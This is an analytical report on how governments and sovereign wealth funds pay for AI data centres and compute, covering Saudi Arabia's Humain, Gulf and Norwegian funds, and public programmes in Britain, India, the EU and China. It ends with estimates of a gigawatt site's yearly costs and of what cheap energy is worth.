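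When a government calls data centres critical, it gives developers a good argument for public help and officials a good argument for disclosing less. British policy gives some grounds for concern about both. Clark and colleagues describe five "AI Growth Zones", where data centres will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Under a voluntary covenant published in October 2026, "exceptionally strategic" sites can also run gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. The direct return in jobs is modest, with a £10 billion campus in Northumberland expected to employ about 400 people. As for secrecy, the cyber security Bill exempts data centre services that the intelligence agencies provide or that handle secret government data.

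The government has a fairly good reply to concerns about secrecy. Most operators would have to disclose more than they do now, including serious near misses, and notify customers who had probably been harmed by an incident. But those reports would go to regulators and customers, not necessarily to the public.

The reply on subsidy is weaker. Designation gives operators no money, but the growth zones and the covenant offer valuable help, and the covenant's tests cover matters such as environmental standards and local skills. The government could ask for emergency capacity in return for this help. Growth zones are sites that can support more than 500 megawatts of data centres, and the health service in the example above would need less than 1 per cent of that for its basic load.

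## How do sovereign wealth funds put money into AI compute?

Saudi Arabia's oil income passes through several companies and contracts before it pays for a running chip. Someone risks money at each stage, but in Humain's case the Saudi state would bear most of the losses, whichever company or fund made the investment.

### From oil income to a running chip

PIF gets its capital from government transfers of cash and shares in state companies, and from its own borrowing and returns. It paid for most of Humain's early growth. Aramco became a Humain shareholder on 1 November 2026. According to the companies' statement, reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco will contribute about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain and not to PIF, so it is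 new money for building. As shareholders, PIF and Aramco lose first if the data centres earn too little. Aramco's private investors would bear little of any loss, because the Saudi state and PIF own more than 97 per cent of the company.

Humain then hires a builder. For one of its largest projects, it chose Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi IT contractor listed on the Riyadh stock exchange. In August, Humain expanded the project from 50 to 250 megawatts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). The agreement is worth more than 6.89 times Al Moammar's 2025 revenue, according to *إم آي إس" توقع عقدا مع "سدايا" بـ 64.6 مليون ريال* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

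Humain releases the work in separate orders. The same newspaper reported two of them in *إم آي إس" تتلقى أمري عمل من "هيوماين* (2026), each worth more than 135 per cent of Al Moammar's 2025 revenue and due to take 16 months. Ordering in stages lets Humain slow down if customers do not appear. But Al Moammar must hire and buy for a job nearly seven times its annual turnover, and could be left with idle staff if the orders stop. If its prices are fixed, it also pays for any overruns.

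Humain also has to buy the chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Once Nvidia has delivered the chips and been paid, it has little further financial risk. The chips start losing value immediately, and their owner bears that loss.

Humain borrows part of the money. On 8 November it signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. The two organisations announced them the next day in a joint statement, carried by TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) gives the terms:

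- Up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million) for buying and installing GPUs, supporting about 25 megawatts of computing.
- Up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, sized for future data centres of up to 1 gigawatt.

A lender normally gets its money back before shareholders receive anything, so it loses money only if the project becomes worth less than the debt. Unlike a commercial bank, however, Infra is a development lender supervised by another state body, the National Development Fund, as Zawya notes.

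Finally, the data centre needs an anchor tenant, a large customer whose long contract makes it possible to finance the project. According to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post by Nexithon Technologies, Infra's lending criteria require at least half of a project's capacity to be under contract or in advanced negotiation when the loan closes. A project could therefore meet this requirement without any signed customers.

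Some of Humain's customers still have only preliminary agreements. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes one with Nebius, an AI cloud company that would take up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts at a campus on the Red Sea.

Together AI, a cloud company in San Francisco, announced a partnership with Humain that includes a new 250-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. The companies expect more than $5 billion in gross annualised revenue in the first year. At 72 GPUs per 100 kilowatts, the site would hold at most 180,000 GPUs, and each would have to earn about $3.20 an hour, day and night. Middle East AI News reports that Aramco's venture capital arm led an $800 million investment round in Together AI in July 2026. Saudi state money therefore backs both the data centre's owner and its customer.

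### What happens if the customer leaves?

The chip loan probably covers only part of the cost of the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs imply that chips for 25 megawatts would cost about $580 million to $690 million, so a loan of $293 million would pay for roughly half at most. Humain's shareholders would have to provide the rest, unless a supplier gave the company credit.

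Suppose the chips cost $600 million, with half lent by Infra and half provided by the shareholders, PIF and Aramco. The customer goes bankrupt before Humain has repaid anything, and the chips sell for $200 million. If Infra has first claim on the chips, it recovers $200 million and loses $100 million, while PIF and Aramco lose their entire $300 million. Nearly all of the $400 million loss falls on the Saudi state, so the loan mainly affects which part of the state records it. Outside investors would bear some of the loss only if the state did not guarantee their money. The actual price, length and security of Infra's loans are undisclosed, according to Nexithon Technologies.

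The risk with the grid loan is instead that demand comes late, since the connections would serve 40 times as much computing as the chip loan supports. Until customers arrive, the state pays for capacity that earns nothing. But a substation keeps its value for decades, and another data centre can use it if the first customer leaves. Nexithon Technologies reads the difference in scale as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. Building the connections first is sensible because they take much longer to get.

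### Building at home with outside money

Even Aramco's cash would cover only a small part of the data centre capacity Humain wants. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the construction contract for that site at $1 billion. At this price, $2.6 billion would pay for about 260 megawatts of buildings, without chips. Humain wants 3 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost about $30 billion for the buildings alone.

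Humain's target has also grown. In September the company was talking about 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). All the data centres in Saudi Arabia totalled 467 megawatts in the first quarter of the year.

Humain has therefore turned to outside investors. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy, told Hancock that PIF had explicitly said its companies "must reduce their draw on the sovereign". Davis thought a listing would bring in permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper, but the public would be investing before Humain had done most of its construction spending.

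Humain may get other money sooner. It is seeking $2.5 billion for a data centre fund, which would help pay for the 250-megawatt Al Moammar project, according to 钛媒体's Chinese news item *沙特人工智能企业Humain寻求设立25亿美元数据中心基金*. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported a partnership between Humain and AirTrunk, a data centre developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension investor.

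Announcements like these tend to come before the money is committed. In January 2026 Infra and Humain published a framework for up to $1.2 billion of lending, enough to support 250 megawatts, but the terms were non-binding, according to City AM's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026). Ten months later they signed loans for $667 million, a little over half that amount. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes these as the first transactions under Infra's data centre programme.

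Foreign shareholders may help with access to chips as well as with costs. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates, another consultancy, told Hancock that Humain was using outside capital to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like the one G42 has. G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If that happened, Abu Dhabi would give up control of its AI champion in return for better access to American chips.

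Qatar brought in a foreign partner from the start. In December 2025, Qai, the AI company owned by the Qatar Investment Authority, announced a $20 billion joint venture with Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, to invest in AI infrastructure in Qatar and selected markets abroad.

### Buying data centres abroad

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, does much of its business outside the UAE. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

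In January 2025 MGX joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as the initial equity investors in Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build data centres in the United States. MGX also belongs to the AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose members include BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. In October 2025 the partnership and its backers agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, for about $40 billion.

MGX is now looking for data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. Warner (2026) reports in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that the partnership and IFM Investors, an Australian fund manager, are in exclusive talks to buy Stack Infrastructure's data centres in Australia, Japan and Malaysia, which could be worth $25 billion. MGX has also explored a deal with DayOne, a Singapore-based data centre company, according to Dina.

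An investor who buys a working data centre gets its land, grid connection and tenants at once. The investor avoids most of the construction risk that Humain takes at home, but pays the seller for having taken that risk. The main dangers are overpaying and losing tenants when their leases end.

Such a purchase gives the UAE income, but not control of the computing power. The chips often belong to the tenants, who have a contractual right to use the building, and the site is subject to the host country's law. Abu Dhabi could not, for example, take over a Malaysian data centre to run its own hospitals in an emergency.

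### Shares in AI laboratories

MGX also holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A laboratory that sells new shares can spend the proceeds on computing, salaries or research, and the shareholder does not decide where the computing is located. If a fund buys existing shares from an employee or an earlier investor, the laboratory receives no money. Laboratory shares are therefore the least direct way to pay for AI compute, and it is doubtful that they secure access to it.

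Owning part of three competitors protects MGX if one of them falls behind. It protects MGX much less if investors lose confidence in AI companies generally, in which case MGX's data centres would probably lose value too. Shareholders are also paid only after lenders and suppliers if a company fails.

Humain is trying to tie such investments to its own data centres. It plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, and Amin has said it will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or employ people in the country. Hancock reports that he told an audience, "We don't do passive investments." The condition should help Humain fill its sites, but if a company fails, Humain loses both its investment and a tenant. Aramco's venture arm is in a similar position with Together AI.

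### Joint funds with outside investors

Abu Dhabi used to invest its own oil wealth abroad, but in June 2026 MGX finished raising a fund of nearly $50 billion with money from other sovereign wealth funds in the region, global pension funds and large institutions. Dina compares MGX with an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money, though its Abu Dhabi backers invest alongside the outside investors.

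In a typical fund of this kind, investors promise a sum and the manager asks for it as deals come up. The investors share gains and losses in proportion to what they put in, and the manager takes fees and part of the profit. Outside money lets Abu Dhabi join bigger deals while risking less of its own wealth. But Abu Dhabi then has to share the profits, and pension funds have no reason to accept a lower return to serve Emirati foreign policy.

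Borrowing can make a joint fund larger still. The founders of the AI Infrastructure Partnership set out in 2024 to raise $30 billion from investors and use debt to reach $100 billion. At that ratio, a 30 per cent fall in the value of the data centres would wipe out the investors' stake before lenders lost any money.

Kuwait has mostly chosen joint ventures. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority, helped launch Helix Digital Infrastructure with Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the American power producer Vistra. The partners committed more than $10 billion, according to The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026), and a former head of Amazon Web Services runs the company. Together, the partners can supply chips, capital and electricity. Kuwait contributes mainly capital and shares the risk without needing a gigawatt of power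 at home.

### How does Norway differ?

Norway's fund probably has more money in AI than MGX does, but it invests only for financial return. Its Nvidia shares alone are worth over $50 billion, more than MGX's whole new fund, but they make up only 2.7 per cent of its portfolio. If Nvidia's share price halved, the fund would lose only about 1.3 per cent of its value. The fund's mandate keeps it almost entirely to listed companies and bonds, and in most cases to less than 10 per cent of a company's votes, so it could not build a company like Humain even if Norwegian ministers wanted it to.

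Norway also shows why totals for the whole sector need care. Global SWF, a research firm that tracks state investors, counted $66 billion of investment in AI and digitalisation by sovereign funds in 2025, led by Mubadala with $12.9 billion, the Kuwaiti fund with $6 billion and the Qatari fund with $4 billion. The total is a fair sign of the funds' interest in technology, but it is a poor estimate of what states spend on AI compute. "Digitalisation" can include software companies with no data centres. A count of new deals also leaves out gains on shares that a fund already holds, which account for much of Norway's exposure, and would probably leave out loans from a development lender such as Infra.

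### Conflicts of interest

Sheikh Tahnoon advises the UAE on national security, chairs both MGX and G42, and has pressed Washington for access to chips. These roles can conflict. For example, MGX might keep a weak investment because selling it would annoy an American partner, and the fund's outside investors would bear part of the loss. MGX's defenders could reply that these investors are experienced and put in nearly $50 billion knowing who the chairman was. But the fund also puts the public wealth of Emirati citizens at stake, and they had no choice about investing it.

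The best-known controversy involves President Trump's family. In 2025 MGX bought a stake in Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, with $2 billion of USD1, a type of digital token called a stablecoin. World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family, issues USD1 and promises to exchange each token for one dollar. It holds reserves to back the tokens and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, reserves of $2 billion would earn $80 million a year until the holder cashed in the tokens. World Liberty announced MGX's choice of USD1 on 1 May 2025, two weeks before Trump helped to unveil the Abu Dhabi campus.

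The New York Times investigated both deals that September and found no evidence of an explicit exchange. Early in 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a more direct connection: days before Trump took office, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million.

The White House replied that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there was no conflict of interest. Trump said he had not known about the share sale, and World Liberty denied any connection with chip policy. The timing proves little by itself, since American technology companies had also lobbied for the chip sales. But the trust is a weak answer, because the president knows what his family owns and can make decisions that affect its value. A conflict of interest exists whenever an official's family stands to gain from a government he is negotiating with, even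 if nobody can prove a bargain.

Saudi state bodies can make a data centre look busier and more profitable than it is if they own it, lend to it and invest in its customers. Rent from Together AI, for example, is weaker evidence of demand because some of the company's capital came from Aramco. A stock market listing would force Humain to publish audited accounts and disclose such connections, but on Amin's timetable it might not list until 2029.

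## How do governments without oil wealth pay for compute?

Most governments have no oil fund to draw on, so they pay for AI compute out of taxes and borrowing. They spend this money in different ways. Britain pays for supercomputers and takes shares in start-ups. India pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own, and the EU promises to buy capacity from data centres that have not been built yet. China steers public and private builders towards Chinese chips.

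### Britain's public supercomputers

Britain's AI Research Resource is the simplest of these arrangements. The state pays for the machines, and British researchers and start-ups use them for free. The resource consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and its first stage cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

The government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) puts the UK's public AI capacity at 2 exaFLOPS in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 by 2030. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second.) The University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* gives 23 instead of 21. Nearly all the growth in 2025 came from switching on one machine, Isambard-AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips when it opened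 in July 2025 and the same number in April 2026.

Those 5,448 chips total 21 exaFLOPS, or a little under 4 petaFLOPS each (a petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS). That is about the rated speed of an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. The 2030 target therefore equals about 109,000 H100s, though Britain could reach it with fewer chips of a newer type.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. The first £250 million bought about 21 exaFLOPS. The government has pledged more than £1 billion for the expansion, and if it spends only that, each pound will have to buy nearly five times as much computing as before. In June 2026 it announced another £750 million for a national AI supercomputer (Astro Awani, *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI*, 2026). If all of the new money counts towards the target, each pound will have to buy less than three times as much as before,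 which better chips could plausibly make possible.

The Cambridge supercomputer's expansion has been slower than promised. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* said £36 million would increase its capacity sixfold by spring 2026. The expansion is based on AMD chips in Dell servers, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). In late April, however, Narayan's figures for Dawn still listed only its original Intel chips, about 1,024 of them.

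A separate national supercomputer, to be run by the university centre EPCC, is still under construction in Edinburgh. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that Narayan signed the last beam of the frame in September. Much of the work it describes is scientific simulation, such as modelling aircraft, floods and blood flow, so the machine will add less to AI capacity than its size suggests.

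### Computing time from a venture fund

In April 2026 Britain also set up the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund that typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a young British AI company. A company it backs can get up to one million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, faster visas for foreign staff, and help with government contracts. The fund has no chips of its own, so these hours are on the same machines academics use.

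One million GPU hours is equivalent to 114 chips running for a year, or about 2 per cent of Isambard-AI. At the $3.20 an hour implied by Humain and Together AI's revenue forecast, those hours would be worth $3.2 million, a big gift for a company that has just raised a few million pounds. They would not be enough to train a leading model. Grok 4 took about 36 times as much computing as they could supply even if the chips ran at their full rated speed, which doesn't happen in real training runs.

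Unlike a research grant, the investment gives the state shares, so taxpayers gain if the company does well. By July the fund had backed four companies. One of them, the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, began inside Alphabet, Google's parent, and probably had easier access to computing than most. The government has since added £140 million, partly to buy AI for public services from British companies. The fund is tiny beside global spending on AI, as some venture capitalists have noted, but it buys small stakes and does not need to match the spending of the American laboratories. Its success depends on finding companies that would otherwise have gone without computing or left the country, and it is too early to tell whether it has done so.

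### India's discount on private chips

India has mostly left ownership of the chips to private companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, data centre companies rent out chips by the hour through a public portal, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for approved users, who include start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. In late 2025 the government counted more than 38,000 GPUs, available at an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. Nvidia designed most of them, and AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google designed the rest.

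Singh and Sengupta put the mission's budget at 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.14 billion), which has to cover models and language tools as well as computing. Large clusters cost $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so the whole budget would have bought 23,000 to 38,000 GPUs, with nothing left for electricity. Renting therefore gave India access to at least as many chips for part of the money. But India has that access only while it keeps paying, and the official count covers chips that companies have offered rather than chips in use.

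Singh and Sengupta doubt that more chips alone would give India much control over AI. In their mathematical model, a country's control over its AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a country scores 0.8 for computing but only 0.2 for data, the product is 0.16. Raising computing to 1 increases the product to only 0.2, while raising data to 0.5 increases it to 0.4. Singh and Sengupta assumed this multiplicative relationship and did not measure it. The assumption is reasonable for India, which has many languages that are poorly represented online. India also funds models trained on Indian languages, such as those of the start-up Sarvam.

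Gulf money also funds computing in India. Woodward and Rogoyski list a supercomputer financed by the UAE among the country's main projects and foreign capital among its remaining dependencies.

Canada refunds part of smaller companies' computing bills and lets them choose the supplier. It set aside up to C$300 million for this in its C$2 billion compute strategy of December 2024. The refund covers two-thirds of the cost with a Canadian supplier and half with a foreign one. This favours domestic data centres without forcing companies to use them, but some of the public money goes to American cloud companies.

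### The EU as a guaranteed customer

On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that private consortia would build and run. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* puts the planned total at €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion is public money. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, is running the call.

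The EU is not paying for construction. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), it considered contributing to the cost of the equipment but chose to promise to buy computing time instead. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides, describes the sequence:

1. A consortium led by an EU-controlled company raises the money and builds the site.
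2. Within 18 months of signing, it starts operating with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s at a medium site or 40,000 at a large one.
3. The EU and the host country then begin to pay, and receive a share of the computing time.
4. The consortium takes up to another year to expand the site to the equivalent of at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100s.

The EU has committed €1 billion, with €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, which member states have not yet agreed. Host countries must at least match the EU's contribution. The public therefore loses little if a site never opens, while the consortium has to finance the whole site before earning anything.

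The promise of public purchases may not satisfy a lender. The EU's purchases can be worth at most 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and an equal national share brings the total to about a third. The consortium must find other customers for the rest. By comparison, Saudi Arabia's Infra wants at least half of a data centre's capacity to be under contract or close to it.

Open Future, a European think tank, points out that under the EU's rules, a gigafactory's anchor tenants could be the American cloud companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. These companies could run their part of the site themselves, and services they sell from it may be exempt from the gigafactory's sovereignty conditions. The EU requires a bidder that relies on a few large customers to set out a plan, with dates, for finding more European ones. Even so, an American tenant that fills most of a building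 makes the loan safer but leaves less capacity for European customers.

The chips will also be American, at least at first (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. The preliminary slides encourage bidders to consider European chips for the expansion, but only where they are competitive.

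### China's domestic chips

China's central government relies heavily on money from local governments, state telecoms companies and private firms, which do most of the building in the eight regional data centre hubs it designated in 2022. Several of these hubs are in western provinces with cheap power. In 2025 the government reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Some provinces offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for operators that used these chips, which helps because they generally need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Some cities also give smaller companies vouchers for computing time.

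The Chinese state spends far more on the chip industry than on compute. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), more for factories and equipment than for data centres. The official total for AI computing, 788 exaFLOPS in mid-2025, is a poor measure of what public money has delivered because it includes private companies' machines and Nvidia chips from before the change of policy.

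When a Chinese data centre buys domestic chips, it also gives a domestic supplier income to improve the next ones. American limits on what China can buy have made this support more urgent. British and Indian purchases mostly support a supplier in California. The Chinese approach would be hard to copy because it requires a domestic industry that can make chips in large numbers.

Japan and Kenya have less ambitious aims. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan as paying for selected models and computing to fall back on, while relying on global supply chains for the rest. Kenya contributes geothermal power to a data centre campus, and foreign partners supply the equipment.

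### How the programmes compare

The table converts pounds and euros to dollars at April 2026 exchange rates. For comparison, the last row shows Colossus 2, a private American data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its cost is an estimate from Woodward and Rogoyski's range for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

| Programme | Money | Running so far | Planned | Users and terms | Chip designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
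| British supercomputers | Up to £2 billion ($2.7 billion) to 2030, including Edinburgh | About 5,400 H100-class and 1,000 Intel chips (April 2026) | Equivalent of 109,000 H100s by 2030 | British researchers and start-ups, free | Nvidia, Intel, AMD |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million ($675 million), plus £140 million | None of its own | None of its own | Companies it backs, up to 1 million GPU hours | As above |
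| IndiaAI Mission | $1.14 billion | Over 38,000 GPUs on offer (late 2025) | No comparable figure | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies, about 75 cents an hour | Mostly Nvidia |
| EU gigafactories | €1 billion ($1.2 billion) committed by the EU; up to €10 billion ($12 billion) of public money planned | None | Equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s | Public bodies through reserved time; other customers pay | Mainly American at first |
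| China | $47.5 billion fund for chipmaking; no single total for data centres | 788 exaFLOPS, public and private (mid-2025) | No comparable figure | Mainly paying customers, some with vouchers | Chinese in new state-funded sites |
| Colossus 2 | About $17–28 billion, private | 550,000 current chips | 1 million chips | Its owner and paying customers | Nvidia |

Colossus 2 already has almost as many chips as all seven gigafactories would have if they used H100s, and its chips are newer. If each is as powerful as two H100s, the site has nearly twice the computing power the whole European programme would have at its minimum full size, and about ten times Britain's target for 2030.

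Governments need much less compute for emergencies. Isambard-AI has almost four times the 1,390 GPUs that the health service in the earlier example needed for ordinary tasks, so Britain may already own enough chips to replace foreign AI in its health service. It would also need a stored model and a plan for taking the chips back from researchers at short notice.

### Should smaller states pool their money?

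Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, among other measures, that states unable to build leading models alone share regional computing capacity. The case for sharing is strongest for training, because everyday inference needs far fewer chips. On their figures, twenty countries paying $150 million to $250 million each could buy a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, while one country spending that sum alone would get about 5,000. Sharing also lets a country with plenty of electricity host machines for one that has little.

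Europe already does this with supercomputers. Scientists across Europe can apply to use EuroHPC's machines. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that one of them, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 machines as deployed, but one of these, Alice Recoque in France, does not arrive until 2027.

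Gigafactories have proved harder to agree on. In 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest, covering at least three million GPUs in total. It planned to open formal bidding in the first quarter of 2026 but did so only on 30 July, with bids due on 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that none had arrived and that the deadline had moved to 3 December. Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of low interest. But in November the organisers gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to finish their budgets and commit the money.

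National budgets cause much of the difficulty, because each government has its own timetable and must persuade its own parliament. Some had hoped to use grants from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, warned in March that governments would have to sign contracts by June and spend the money by August. Bidding opened a month after the contract deadline. Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, blames bureaucracy for delaying the Czech national plan.

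Every government would also like the data centre to be in its own country. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) names Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of plans for the largest sites, but there will be only three sites of that size. The organisers expect the seven sites to be in at least seven member states. This makes the programme easier to agree on but gives up some of the benefit of pooling, since no site has to be larger than 100,000 H100 equivalents.

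EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the bidding opened, explains that a country has to pay only for a site on its own territory. A country that commits money but does not get a site can still buy computing time afterwards but does not have to. It can therefore make sense for a small state to let a neighbour take the risk and then buy computing time later. If every small state does this, the consortium building the gigafactory has too few guaranteed buyers to borrow against.

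Governments cannot settle the matter among themselves either, because the rules give them no part in choosing the winning bids. This is meant to keep the selection fair and to prevent a country's contribution from counting as a subsidy to a favoured company. It also makes joint projects harder to arrange, since companies, not governments, must put together the cross-border bids. Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* nevertheless describes Poland as seeking a joint bid with the Baltic states.

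Delay helps the companies in one way. The minimum size of a gigafactory is defined in terms of a 2022 chip, and better chips come out every year or two, so a consortium that starts later needs fewer chips to reach the minimum. Larger offers do have an advantage in the selection, but a site that only just meets the minimum in 2029 will be much further behind the leading private data centres than the same site would have been in 2026.

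## What does a large AI data centre cost, and how long does it stay useful?

A data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs roughly $9 billion a year to own and run. About two-thirds of that comes from the falling value of the chips and the hardware around them, and only about 6 per cent is electricity. Cheap energy, the Gulf states' best-known advantage, therefore does little to lower the total cost.

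### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

A data centre's yearly cost is the price of its hardware divided by the hardware's working life, plus the price of its buildings divided by their working life, plus the costs of power and capital.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion to build. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of this, and everything else, including land, labour and cooling equipment, accounts for $14 billion. If the hardware lasts five years and the buildings last fifteen, the hardware loses $6 billion of its value each year and the buildings lose $0.9 billion.

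Epoch AI's model of annual costs uses American averages for power. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the servers run at 71 per cent of full load, and cooling and electrical losses add 14 per cent to their electricity use. The site therefore uses 7.1 terawatt-hours a year, at a cost of about $0.6 billion.

The cost of capital is the interest lenders charge and the return shareholders could have earned elsewhere. Because the equipment loses value steadily, the owner has an average of about half of the $44 billion tied up in it. At an assumed rate of 8 per cent, this capital costs $1.8 billion a year.

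| Yearly cost, $ billion | Hardware lasts 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cost of capital | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 13.3 | 9.3 | 7.6 |

Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion, even though it also includes staff, maintenance, water and taxes, so Epoch AI evidently assumes cheaper equipment. The total rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Both calculations leave out insurance and protection against attack, which have mattered more in the Gulf since the war of 2026.

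Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a data centre with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips to cost $47 billion per gigawatt to build, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Epoch AI estimates $32 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene, which will need roughly a gigawatt. Foxconn also expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, but this seems too high for an industrial customer, since it works out at nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at full use.

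Construction costs vary more from country to country than hardware costs do. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes about $6 million per megawatt in China. The estimate for Humain's new Riyadh site is $10 million per megawatt, compared with $14 million in Epoch AI's figures for the United States. These numbers may not cover exactly the same work. If they do, building a gigawatt of capacity in Saudi Arabia would cost $4 billion less than in the United States, a saving of a little over $400 million a year including the cost of capital.

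The price of the chips affects the total cost more than the price of power or cooling equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on research by the investment firm Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at about 6 per cent of the capital cost, transformers at 5 per cent and cooling at 4 per cent. It also reports that the factories making Nvidia's GB200 chips receive only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. Much of the rest of the chip price is the designer's profit. Designers of custom chips take a lower margin of around 50 per cent, so a buyer using those chips could get nearly 19 per cent more racks for the same money. On a $44 billion site, that is equivalent to saving about $7 billion.

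### What is cheap energy worth?

A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, so each cent off the price per kilowatt-hour saves about $88 million a year. If a Gulf site paid four cents less than an American one, roughly half the American average price, it would save about $350 million a year. Its computing hardware loses $6 billion in value over the same year, 17 times as much. The electricity savings would take twenty years to match the $7 billion saved by cheaper chips.

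When a Gulf state sells gas cheaply to a power station, part of the saving is a subsidy, because the state gives up the chance to export that gas at the world price.

The Middle East Institute describes energy abundance as the Gulf's "decisive structural advantage". The figures support this only if the advantage is having enough power soon enough, rather than having cheap power. A fleet of chips waiting for a grid connection loses about $115 million a week, so three weeks of delay cancel out a year's savings from cheap electricity. The six Gulf monarchies generated about 756 terawatt-hours in 2023. A gigawatt of constant demand would take just over 1 per cent of that, and the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi nearly 6 per cent. A government that owns the utility can also decide which customer to connect first.

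American developers can also build quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centres of at least a gigawatt were due to start operating in 2026, and that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to that size in 12 months. The Gulf has to compete with these sites rather than with the average American project, which waits years for a grid connection.

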